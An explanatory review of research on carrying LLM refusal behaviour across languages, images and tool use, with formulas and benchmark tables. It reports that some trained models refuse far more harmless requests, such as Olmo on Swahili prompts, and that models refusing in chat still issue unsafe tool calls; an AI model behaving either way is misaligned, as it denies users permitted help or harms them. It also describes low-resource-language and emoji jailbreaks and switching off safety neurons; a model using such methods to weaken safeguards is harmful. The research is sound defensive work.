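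LASA works less well when a request's harmful meaning is only implied. Yang and colleagues tested requests in which emoji replaced words. When the emoji corresponded closely to the original words, LASA's attack success rate was 3%. When they only hinted at the meaning, it was 11%, compared with 4% for ORPO. The researchers think the model has to work out such requests in several steps, so the harm is not yet explicit at the layer the classifier reads.

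The exact Swahili figures are also less reliable than the English ones. GPT-4o graded the responses, and when the team checked 200 of its judgements by hand, it was right 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% of the time in Swahili. Even so, grading errors alone probably don't explain a fall from about half to 13%.

### Calculating the correction without training

Liang and colleagues avoid training altogether. They calculate a change to the weights that makes a model's safety neurons respond to harmful Bengali prompts more as they respond to the English versions. At a given layer, let X hold the activations that harmful low-resource prompts produce, with one row per prompt, and let W hold the weights of the safety neurons. If Y holds the neurons' activations on the English prompts, the gap to close is D = Y − XW. The method then looks for the change ΔW that minimises:

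```
‖X ΔW − D‖² + γ ‖X₀ ΔW‖² + λ ‖ΔW‖²      with rank(ΔW) ≤ r
```

The first term closes the gap to English. The second, in which X₀ holds activations from harmless prompts, limits how much the edit affects those prompts. The third keeps the edit small. Without the limit on rank, the answer is a standard formula from regression:

```
Q = XᵀX + γ X₀ᵀX₀ + λI
M = Q⁻¹ XᵀD
```

Suppose every quantity is a single number, with X = 2, D = 3, X₀ = 1, γ = 1 and λ = 1. Then M = 6 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 1. The edit moves the harmful activation by 2, which closes two-thirds of the gap, and moves the harmless one by 1. A larger γ would move the harmless activation less but would also close less of the gap. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so harmful and harmless prompts can differ in direction, and an edit can affect one group much more than the other.

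Limiting the rank restricts the edit to r directions, which helps keep it from overfitting a small sample. To apply the limit, the method factors Q into RᵀR, keeps the r largest singular components of RM, and multiplies the result by R⁻¹. The calculation ignores the non-linear step inside each neuron, so the match with English is only approximate. Very few directions were enough. In Llama 3.2 1B, a rank-4 edit lowered the average attack success rate from 28.3% to 15.4%, and a rank-512 edit lowered it to 16.2%.

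The team tested seven small models on 313 harmful prompts in eight languages. In Bengali, unsafe responses fell from 98 to 60 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 110 to 65 in Llama 3.2 3B. In Hebrew, they rose slightly in both Llama models, from 109 to 115 in the smaller and from 39 to 46 in the larger. Averaged over the languages, MPO reduced unsafe responses more than the edit did in all five Qwen models and less in both Llama models.

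Combining MPO with the edit usually worked best. Qwen2.5 7B gave 25 unsafe Bengali responses after MPO alone and 11 after MPO plus the edit. This is the most practical result in the paper, because the edit is easy to add to a model that has already had behavioural training. The edit needs well-chosen reference prompts, however. When the team calculated it from only the prompts meant to protect general ability, Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate rose to 68.6% and its accuracy on mathematics fell almost to zero.

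### Shared neurons and pathways

Sparse weight editing assumes that safety depends on a small set of neurons. *Who Transfers Safety?* examines how much of that set languages share. The paper defines a neuron as a single row or column of the attention matrices, which move information between tokens. The researchers switched off each neuron in turn and measured how far the model's output vector moved. For each language, they selected the 3% of neurons in each layer with the largest effect on responses to jailbreak prompts, then excluded those that also ranked in the top 3% for ordinary prompts.

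```
safety(L) = top 3% on jailbreaks, minus top 3% on ordinary prompts
shared(L) = neurons in both safety(L) and safety(English)
```

The shared neurons make up less than 0.3% of the total. Switching them off in Qwen3 8B raised the attack success rate in languages other than English from 18.1% to 27.6% on AdvBench-x, a translated benchmark. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 18.4%. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the shared neurons had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 34.3% to 40.7%. Switching off each language's full set of safety neurons raised Llama's average rate, including English, from 30.2% to 67.0%, which suggests that much of its refusal behaviour depends on neurons outside the shared set.

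The researchers then trained only the English safety neurons, which hold 0.5% to 0.6% of the weights, on 802 jailbreak prompts with safe responses and their translations. Llama's attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 31.5% to 2.2%. Training all the weights on the same data lowered it to 3.8%.

In one control experiment, training an equal number of random neurons on the same data still reduced Llama's rate to 13.1%, so much of the reduction came from the multilingual data. In another, training on high-resource data alone had erratic effects, so English training can't be relied on to spread safety by itself. High-resource training lowered Llama's rate on AdvBench-x from 30.2% to 7.2% but raised Gemma 2 9B's from 7.8% to 42.9%.

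The strongest evidence for a general connection between languages comes from leaving one language out of the training data and then testing the model in it. Before training, attacks in Bengali succeeded against Llama 66% of the time on AdvBench-x and 73% on MultiJail. After training in other languages but not Bengali, the rates fell to 12.8% and 15.2%. With Bengali included, they were 0.6% and 6.0%. Most of the improvement therefore required no Bengali safety data, but adding it removed much of the remaining risk. The other languages included Nepali, which is related to Bengali, so a language with no relatives in the training data might improve less.

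Miao, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) that a list of neurons misses how they work together. They look for pathways, which are links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. Two neurons count as linked if they tend to be active together on harmful prompts, and more so than on harmless ones. They also count as linked if replacing the first neuron's activation with its average on harmless prompts changes the second much more than a similar change to a random neuron would. A shared pathway is a link that appears in both English and another language.

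Disabling the shared pathways in Qwen3 8B raised its attack success rate on AdvBench-x from 32.5% to 91.7%, while disabling random ones had almost no effect. Oddly, disabling all of a language's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised the rate only to 82.7%. The shared pathways clearly matter, but describing them as a bridge between languages leaves out how they interact with the others.

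Training pathways worked slightly better than training neurons. On MultiJail, Gemma 2 9B's average attack success rate across five languages fell from 12.3% to 3.3% with the shared-neuron method, and to 2.3% when Miao and colleagues trained the pathways instead.

### From text to images

The same reasoning applies to images. A vision-language model converts an image into vectors that its language model processes alongside text. If most of its safety training used text, a harmful request inside a picture may not produce the activations that lead to refusal. In text-guided alignment, the developer pairs images with written descriptions and trains the model to bring each image's activations closer to those of its description. The aim is for a harmful image to trigger the refusal the model learned from text, without new examples of harmful images. *One Anchor for All* instead tuned shared safety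 neurons in vision-language models on English data alone.

Safety can even pass from a language model to a separate model that generates pictures or video. The developer first finds a safety direction in the language model from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. A simple map, fitted on harmless prompts that both models process, then converts the direction into the generator's own activation space:

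```
fit on harmless prompts:   h(generator) ≈ A h(language model)
transfer the direction:    v(generator) = A v(language model)
```

The generator never needs unsafe training data. But the map is trained only on harmless material, so it will be accurate for violent or sexual content only if the two models' spaces correspond in the same way for that content.

*BIRD* gives some idea of when this kind of transfer will work. It trains a student model to copy the structure of a teacher's representations, and in image classification it improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images by up to 18% over the next best method. The teacher could be 25 times smaller than the student. Across more than 400 pairs of teachers and students, three measurable properties of the teacher's representations explained up to 85% of the variation in success. The method also improved the safety of language models when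 combined with DPO. If similar measurements predicted the transfer of refusal, a developer could choose a good source model before training.

### Teaching judgements or reorganising categories

Most of these methods use English as the standard and move the representations of other languages towards it. A more ambitious version of the view uses human judgement as the standard. Its proponents argue that a system will learn people's values more easily if it represents the world as people do.

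Any learner has to judge new actions by their similarity to familiar ones. Suppose a system learns that people disapprove of reading someone's diary. It can also avoid reading a person's private messages if it represents that as a similar act, but if it groups the diary with library books, it will wrongly conclude that people disapprove of reading those too. Researchers tested this with simulated agents that chose among actions described in text and received rewards based on human value judgements. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's explored more safely while learning and generalised better, for ten kinds of values including fairness and honesty.

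*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to language models. Li, Teng and colleagues are a different team from Li, Yong and Bach, who ran the toxicity experiment. The paper draws on prototype theory, a psychological account in which people organise a category around its most typical members. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and torturing an animal is a more typical case of cruelty than forgetting to fill its water bowl. Because people judge new cases by how closely they resemble typical ones, they can recognise a kind of wrong they already know when it takes a new form.

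The team examined 23 language models and found that many did not clearly separate opposed moral categories, or did not preserve the differences between more and less typical cases within a category. Larger models and models at later stages of alignment training had the same problems.

The researchers then used the same 251,334 human moral annotations to train models in two ways. Standard behavioural training taught the models to give the intended judgements in their responses. Representational similarity optimisation instead changed the models' internal vectors, without training on any responses, so that their grouping of moral cases followed the human judgements.

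| Outcome | Behavioural training | Aligning the categories |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral judgements | Learned as intended | Smaller gains |
| Internal moral categories | Largely unchanged | Reorganised |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | Worse | Better across model sizes, benchmarks and attack strategies |

This is the most direct comparison between the two approaches because both methods learned from the same annotations. In the multilingual experiments, the methods often differ in how much data they use and in which languages. Here, the data can't explain why behavioural training made the models easier to attack while aligning the categories made them harder to attack. Both methods also involved fine-tuning, which in many forms can weaken a model's existing refusals. That might explain the damage from behavioural training, but not why aligning the categories had the opposite effect.

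The result is narrower than it may seem. The behavioural training taught moral judgements, whereas developers' usual safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals and might hold up better under attack. The attacks also disguised harmful requests in new forms rather than translating them into a language such as Swahili. A model with well-organised moral categories should in principle recognise a harmful request in any language it understands, but the comparison doesn't test that. The smaller gains in explicit judgement also matter, because a model that resists attacks can still give poor moral advice.

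Findings also differ on how badly models organise moral concepts to begin with. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into broad types such as care and fairness. It reports that, without special training, models' activations separate these types much as human-labelled text does. The two findings are partly compatible, because a model could distinguish broad types of concern and still miss degrees of typicality within them. However, Li, Teng and colleagues also found confusion between opposed categories, so some of the difference must come from the choice of measure.

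### What deliberate alignment costs

Aligning representations saves a developer from writing responses in each language, but most of these methods still need material in the languages they are meant to help.

| Method | Material in other languages | What the developer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss | Translations of every training prompt | All the weights |
| LASA | Translated queries to find the layer, plus safety data in Chinese and Korean | All the weights, plus a classifier that runs with the model |
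| Sparse weight editing | Harmful and harmless prompts | The weights of the safety neurons |
| Shared safety neurons | Translated prompts and responses | 0.5% to 0.6% of the weights |

The consistency loss requires translating 2,835 prompts into nine additional languages, for a total of more than 25,000 translations. Machine translation makes that affordable, and the whole training set has about 1.8 million tokens, compared with roughly 15 million for MPO. Unexpectedly, worse translations lowered accuracy but had little effect on safety, so a developer who checked only safety would have missed the damage. When Bu and colleagues used a weaker translator or deliberately corrupted 30% of the sentences, the share of safe responses stayed at about 96%. But Qwen's multilingual accuracy, already down to 52.7%, fell to 47.8% with the weaker translator and 45.8% with the corrupted sentences.

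All of these methods also require access to a model's weights or activations. The company that makes a closed commercial model has that access, but a hospital or government that rents the model usually doesn't. Open-weight models give everyone access, including attackers, and *Who Transfers Safety?* warns that attackers could use a list of safety neurons to choose what to disable.

Using English as the reference point also has a drawback. The consistency loss helped less when the English training was weaker, so gaps in the English data are likely to spread to other languages. English data may also miss harms specific to another culture, or spread standards that speakers of the other language don't share. Finding those gaps takes people who know the language. Once a developer has hired them and collected harmful prompts in Kurdish, adding good Kurdish responses and training on them directly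 is much less work.

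## The case for training safe behaviour in every domain

Training a model on harmful Kurdish requests paired with good responses directly teaches the behaviour the developer wants, while changing the model's internal vectors may not produce it. Direct training also works when no safety has carried over from English. Ivanova found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92% in Tajik, so the model had almost no inherited safety to strengthen in Tajik. Direct training can also cover local harms that English safety data leaves out.

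Training on outputs also has risks, and in the experiment with moral annotations it made models easier to attack. Training refusal directly has had better results, but those experiments don't show that every language needs its own data.

### Restoring refusal in twelve European languages

For a controlled test described in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, researchers built RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. They took versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose harmfulness direction had been removed by other developers, then used DPO with different mixes of languages to restore refusal. The starting models answered most harmful prompts, so the effect of the training is easy to see. The table shows attack success rates on 1,400 new prompts per language. The better-resourced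 languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the other six are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, better-resourced | 8B, other six | 70B, better-resourced | 70B, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six better-resourced languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
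| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

After the 70B model was trained on English data alone, attacks still succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. With all twelve languages in the training data, those rates fell to 1.5% and 0.7%. The full set is twelve times larger than the English one, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. But training on the six better-resourced languages, with six times as much data as the English set, only reduced the Slovenian rate to 11.1%. The language of the data therefore seems to matter as well as the amount.

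The 8B model gave a different result. In the published figures, its attack success rate averaged 2.5% after training in English alone and 3.5% after training in all twelve languages, although NASK, the Polish research institute behind the dataset, says on its project page that training in all twelve worked best for both models. But English-only training made the 8B model much less likely to respond in the user's language, so a Czech speaker might get a safe response but be unable to read it. The drops were nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

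The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples each, which makes this the fairest comparison between English and local data. In seven of the eleven other languages, English training gave a lower attack success rate than training in the language itself. In Latvian, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training transferred poorly to English, and the model still answered 35% of harmful English prompts. English may have had a head start, since Llama probably first learned to refuse mostly in English, and removing one direction may not have erased everything it had learned.

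None of this training reduced the models' general knowledge by much. On Global MMLU, a multilingual set of exam-style questions, training in all twelve languages lowered the average score by 0.3 points for the 8B model and 0.2 points for the 70B model. Grammatical correctness in everyday writing tasks also declined, most in the languages with fewer resources.

*How I Aligned Your Model* includes an outside test of a RefusEU-trained version of the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. On MultiJail, attacks on this model succeeded an average of 0.0% of the time across nine languages other than English, compared with 3.3% for the original model. Only Italian is also in RefusEU, and the other eight languages include Swahili and Bengali. The effect of training in several European languages thus seems to have spread to unrelated ones. But every preferred response in RefusEU is a refusal, so the model may also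 have learned to refuse harmless requests. MultiJail would not reveal this because it contains only harmful prompts.

### What Italian data adds

In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) compared English-only and bilingual training more directly by fine-tuning small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on safety data in English alone or in English and Italian. Most models were significantly less safe in Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to improve Italian safety, and it made some models worse. But adding Italian data didn't reliably solve the problem either, because bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. Careful prompting generally helped more.

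In the RefusEU experiments, Italian data seemed to help as part of a larger mix, but it was a poor substitute for English data. In the 70B model, the attack success rate in Italian was 3.7% after English training and 0.9% after training in all twelve languages. In the 8B model, it was 2.9% after English training, 4.7% after the same amount of Italian training and 2.4% after training in all twelve.

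### Borrowing the target from English

Machine translation makes it easy to produce training data in many languages, but its errors can spoil the data. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used Google Translate to translate 100 English prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe response, into six languages. Ordinary DPO on all 700 examples lowered Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate in Korean from 52.4% to 15.9%, but hardly changed it in Swahili.

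Their own method, multilingual reward gap optimisation, is the MPO that Bu's and Yang's teams used for comparison. For each example, it calculates how much more probable the safe response is than the unsafe one, then pushes the gap in the other language towards the English gap:

```
gap     = log p(safe) / length(safe) − log p(unsafe) / length(unsafe)
L(gap)  = (β · gap(Swahili) − gap(English))²
L(keep) = ‖h(English) − h₀(English)‖²
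```

Dividing by length prevents a long response from scoring lower just because it has more tokens. The English gap comes from the model before training and stays fixed. β is a scaling factor. Suppose the safe and unsafe English responses average −1.0 and −2.5 per token, for a gap of 1.5, and the Swahili ones average −3.0 and −3.1, for a gap of 0.1. With β = 1, the loss is (0.1 − 1.5)² = 1.96. Training can reduce it by making the safe Swahili response more probable or the unsafe one less probable. The last term keeps the model's English activations, h, close to their original values, h₀.

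The gap is a sensible target because it was related to safety before the training. In Llama, it averaged 1.58 in English, where 9% of attacks succeeded, and 0.05 in Swahili, where 57% did. The table shows Llama's attack success rates on MultiJail.

| Method | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.6% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
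| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.7% | 31.4% | 31.8% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

MPO also did best with each of three translation models of different quality, while the results of the other methods varied considerably. But it needed the English target. When the team used the Swahili gap instead, the average attack success rate rose to 44.5%, higher than before training. Any weaknesses in the model's English safety therefore carry over to other languages. Zhao and colleagues defend the choice of English by arguing that safety guidelines apply to users everywhere, and they leave differences in cultural values to future work.

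Outside tests have been less favourable. Liang and colleagues found that MPO made Llama 3.2 1B safer in seven of eight languages but increased unsafe Hebrew responses from 109 to 135 out of 313. When *How I Aligned Your Model* tested a public MPO version of Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time on average, slightly more than the 3.3% for the original model. Zhao's team had counted irrelevant responses as successful attacks, which helps explain why the original model did so much worse in their test. Much of MPO's improvement may come from replacing irrelevant responses with clear refusals.

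### Translating the reasoning as well

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they respond, so a developer who translates the prompts in a safety dataset must also decide whether to translate the example reasoning or leave it in English. Al Sahili compared the two approaches in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (2026), a five-week project for BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses. The experiment used one model with 1.5 billion parameters and a safety dataset of about 1,000 English examples.

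On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses averaged 37.4% across five languages before training and 66.0% after English-only training. It rose to 80.5% with translated prompts, and to 82.6% when the reasoning was also in the user's language. Most of the gain over English-only training therefore came from translating the prompts, although Al Sahili emphasises the translated reasoning. Translating the reasoning added about two points on StrongREJECT and one on a second benchmark, which could easily be noise in a small project with an automated judge. More interestingly, the model with translated reasoning was often safer in English too.

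### Local harms and the cost of covering them

Translating English safety data can't add examples of harms that the English data doesn't cover. A request might involve a local extremist movement, a historical atrocity or a slur against one community, and a model that doesn't know the reference may not recognise the harm. Native speakers can supply such examples. For instance, human annotators created all of *PLLuM-Align* (2025), a Polish dataset of preferred responses that reflects local language and culture. The obvious objection is that nobody can afford to repeat this work for thousands of languages.

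*How I Aligned Your Model* uses templates to make safety prompts easier to produce in many languages. Language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the method first replaces the harmful phrase with a neutral placeholder, such as "illicit substance". A model translates this template, then replaces the placeholder with a harmful term, a harmless one or a local name. For the local names, a model compiles a list of groups, events and institutions for each language. Automated judges then check the finished prompts. From 2,500 English prompts, the researchers produced more than a million in 44 languages. Safety experts who speak the languages reviewed samples in 11 of them and rated their cultural fit at 4.5 out of 5, although each language had only one or two reviewers.

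In the main test, five of seven leading open models answered the local versions less often than plain translations, but the local versions exposed different weaknesses. When the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only the names, fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in at least one version succeeded in both. A developer who tested only translations would miss many of these failures.

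The researchers then trained several models on harmful and harmless prompts, with responses from another language model, and applied DPO afterwards. The table shows results before and after both stages. The first two measures are averages over up to 60 languages, and the third is GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
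| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

All three models became much safer but got worse at mathematics, a decline the researchers attribute partly to aggressive fine-tuning. Including harmless prompts in the training data also didn't always prevent over-refusal. Olmo refused 0.3% of harmless Swahili prompts before training and 45.1% afterwards. The expert reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so the true rate of over-refusal is probably lower, but doubtful labels can't easily explain such a large increase.

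The training also helped in 16 languages that it did not include. In those languages, the success rate of attacks on Llama with translated prompts fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost as much as in the training languages. Transfer was sometimes weaker. In Zulu, for example, the rate for Apertus fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Still, these results resolve much of the objection about cost, because a developer may need safety data in dozens of languages rather than thousands, and can rely on inheritance for many of the others after testing them.

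### From chat to tools

Unlike a new language, which changes the wording of a request, a new task can change what the model has to do. A model working as an agent can respond with text or with a tool call, which is a structured command for other software to carry out, such as one to make a bank transfer. Refusing in words and declining to issue a command are different behaviours, and training one may not produce the other.

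In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave five open models a chat version of each request and a matching version with tools available. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those that requested protected patient data or skipped a required approval. Qwen3 14B refused about 289 of the requests in chat, but it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those (52%) when it had tools. The table gives this percentage for each model across all the system prompts the team tried (the standing instructions a model receives before a request), then separately for neutral prompts and for prompts with explicit safety rules.

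| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe with tools | Neutral instructions | Safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its safety with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety instructions helped every model, and in Gemma they nearly closed the gap between chat and tool use.

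Strengthening the harmfulness direction was less effective. In four of the five models, this direction was less active with tools than in chat. When Gupta and colleagues restored it to its chat level, they prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model stopped using tools instead of making safer calls. A developer who wants an agent to use its tools safely probably has to train that behaviour directly.

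The experiment's prompts with tools also named specific tools, so their wording may account for part of the gap, and all five models are well behind the current frontier. But *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models refused fewer harmful tasks once they had access to tools, and fewer still when told to use them. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a similar decline in models that handle images, including proprietary ones. As the results from tools accumulate, the original request becomes less prominent in the model's input. Repeating the request and image just before the final response restored some of the refusals.

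The best evidence that chat training can carry over to tools comes from *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which studied models that can call a tool to retrieve information. When a model made a call for a harmful request, it also refused in words in the same turn about a third of the time. The researchers then trained four models to refuse in plain text, without any tool examples. The share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo 12B, by 54.8 in Hermes 3 and by only 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. These three models still made the harmless calls in the test. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls dropped to 80.7%.

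This pilot had one training run per model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It still shows that some of the safety gap between chat and tool use can close without tool-specific safety data. The researchers propose comparing training on text refusals, on tool decisions and on both, with the same budget for each. This would show how much direct training adds for agents, which none of these studies measures.

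## Why transfer fails: harm not represented, or represented and not acted on

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Khmer may not represent the Khmer request as harmful, or it may represent the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. The user sees the same response in both cases.

The two failures need different repairs. If the model doesn't represent harm in Khmer, it needs new training, either in Khmer or in a way that ties Khmer more closely to English. If the representation exists but has too little effect, the developer may only need to recalibrate the model with a few dozen examples, for instance by making it refuse at a lower harmfulness score in Khmer. In 2025 Verma and Bharadwaj, among others, blamed weak representations. The largest study since then suggests that the representations mostly exist but have too little effect, though its evidence is weaker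 for the languages with the least data.

### Refusals fall while the scores stay apart

Aziz and colleagues compared 23 languages using machine translations of the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless English prompts. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each model refused.

| Languages | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 high-resource | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
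| 7 medium-resource | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| 6 low-resource | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |

The models refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so they had not simply become erratic. Some individual results don't fit the averages. Llama refused just 57.0% of harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language. In Yorùbá, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

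To see whether the models represented harm, the team calculated a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages. They used the layer where removing that direction reduced refusals most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. They then scored every prompt along the direction and used AUC to measure how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts. AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

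Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, including some with few refusals. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger addition.

If a downward shift is the main problem, correcting for it should help. The team's training-free method does this by using a classifier to determine when to add the direction. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language, the method's selectivity (the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts) averaged 54.5 points in the low-resource languages across the three models.

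Two earlier methods did much worse with the same data. CAST, which adds a direction when a prompt's activation is similar enough to those of harmful prompts, scored 33.6 on average, slightly below the unmodified models' 34.0. AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of two directions for each prompt, scored only 6.8 because it refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

The new method still left many harmful prompts unrefused, for reasons that varied by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the prompts that the model still didn't refuse. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 68% of them, but the model didn't refuse even after the push. Amharic was the extreme case for Qwen. The classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts, but 52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts were flagged and still not refused after the push. Changing the classifier's threshold can't fix failures on prompts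 it already flags. Some of these failures may not be dangerous, because the automated judge counted garbled and irrelevant replies as failures to refuse.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The high AUCs depend on an easy comparison. The harmful prompts came from collections such as AdvBench, a set of blunt requests for help with crimes and other harms. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two sets of prompts differ in topic, wording and length, so a score could separate them without tracking harm.

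Balani and Panda (2026) made the comparison harder in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained a probe on English activations and applied it to nine other languages, first with AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and then with XSTest prompts. XSTest's safe requests resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A classifier that used only prompt length had an AUC of 0.69 on the easy set and 0.53 on XSTest, so length was little help on XSTest. The table shows the probe's AUC for some of the languages in Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

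| Language | Qwen, easy prompts | Qwen, look-alike prompts | Aya, look-alike prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The probe worked almost perfectly on the easy prompts in every language. On the look-alike prompts, it was still useful in Swahili and Telugu but hardly better than guessing in Amharic. Aziz's team claimed only that harm information is not completely absent in these languages, and the Swahili and Telugu results are consistent with that. The Amharic result suggests that much of the apparent separation in that language came from surface cues.

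Bad translation doesn't seem to be the main cause. By an automatic measure, the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The way a model splits words into tokens may contribute. Qwen needs about eight Telugu tokens for each English word, which could spread the meaning across too many tokens. But it needs about five for both Hindi and Amharic, and the AUC fell far less in Hindi than in Amharic. With only nine languages, the effect of a language's resources was no longer statistically significant once Balani and Panda accounted for both translation quality and the number of tokens per word.

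Their paper also describes the XSTest prompts inconsistently, and one passage calls both groups safe. This is probably an error in the description, not in the experiment, because the group sizes match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.

A probe trained in English can also miss harm information that the model keeps elsewhere for other languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) instead trained probes in each of 18 languages. They wrote harmless versions of 385 harmful prompts, replacing the harmful phrase but keeping the length and sentence structure. In all three models, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 in the 13 better-resourced languages, including Swahili. For Yorùbá and Zulu, it fell towards 0.5, which is chance, in the late layers. In Guaraní, the activations of harmful and harmless prompts overlapped at every layer.

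Swahili is therefore the clearest case of harm that a model represents without acting on it. In the same study, Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful Swahili prompts, although a Swahili probe could distinguish them from the harmless versions. Because the harmless versions lacked the harmful phrases, the probe may have learned to detect alarming vocabulary instead of harm. A stronger test would train the probe in Swahili and include harmless prompts with the same vocabulary.

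### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong and colleagues, who measured how much of the English harm signal survives in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, seem to contradict all this. For each language L, they calculated:

```
r(en)       = μ(harmful, English) − μ(safe, English)
r(L)        = μ(harmful, L) − μ(safe, L)
retained(L) = 100 × [ r(en) · r(L) ] / [ r(en) · r(en) ]
```

The retained component is the gap between harmful and safe prompts along the English direction, as a percentage of the same gap in English. At 100% the gap is as large as in English, and at 0% harmful and safe prompts score the same on average. A negative value means harmful prompts score lower than safe ones. The table gives the results for literal translations.

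| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. A small retained component is compatible with near-perfect separation, so low retention is weaker evidence for a missing representation than it appears.

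Suppose that English harmful prompts score 8 on average along the harmfulness direction, harmless ones score 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. In another language, harmful prompts average 2.6 and harmless ones 2.0. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then:

```
retained = (2.6 − 2.0) / (8 − 2) = 0.6 / 6 = 10%
AUC      = Φ( 0.6 / (0.2 × √2) ) = Φ(2.12) ≈ 0.98
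```

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The language retains a tenth of the English signal, and the scores still separate the two groups almost perfectly, but the model refuses nothing because the average harmful prompt scores 17 standard deviations below the threshold.

Recalibration would work well in this case. With a threshold of 2.3, the model would refuse 93% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones. Adding 3.7 to every score would have the same effect without moving the threshold. Adding 6 would make the model refuse everything.

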